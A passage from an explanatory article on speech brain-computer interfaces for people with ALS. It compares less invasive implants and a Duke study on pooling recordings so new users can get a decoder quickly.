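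Other companies are trying less invasive designs. Precision Neuroscience presented its Layer 7 implant in a poster at an ALS conference in August 2026, according to ALS News Today's *ALS Nexus 2026* (2026). Another design uses electrodes on a stent that reaches the brain through a blood vessel. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* reports stable signals for a year in three people with ALS and for six months in two more. That implant is for controlling digital devices, however, and the paper does not cover its complications. A less risky operation might suit someone who mainly wants to click, but neither report shows that such an implant can decode full sentences.

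A product would also have to adapt quickly to each new user's brain signals. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* describes a 2026 study that pooled recordings from several people. The researchers first aligned the recordings, because electrodes in different brains pick up different patterns for the same sound. They could then build a working decoder with as little as five minutes of data from a new person. Harrell's decoder needed half an hour of recordings to start with a 50-word vocabulary.

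The Duke recordings came from patients who were awake during brain surgery, not from long-term implant users. Someone who has been unable to speak clearly for years may produce different patterns of brain activity, and can't provide clear speech to align them with. If the method works for such people too, each new user could start with a decoder already trained on other people's recordings, and Harrell's thousands of recorded sentences would be useful to others.
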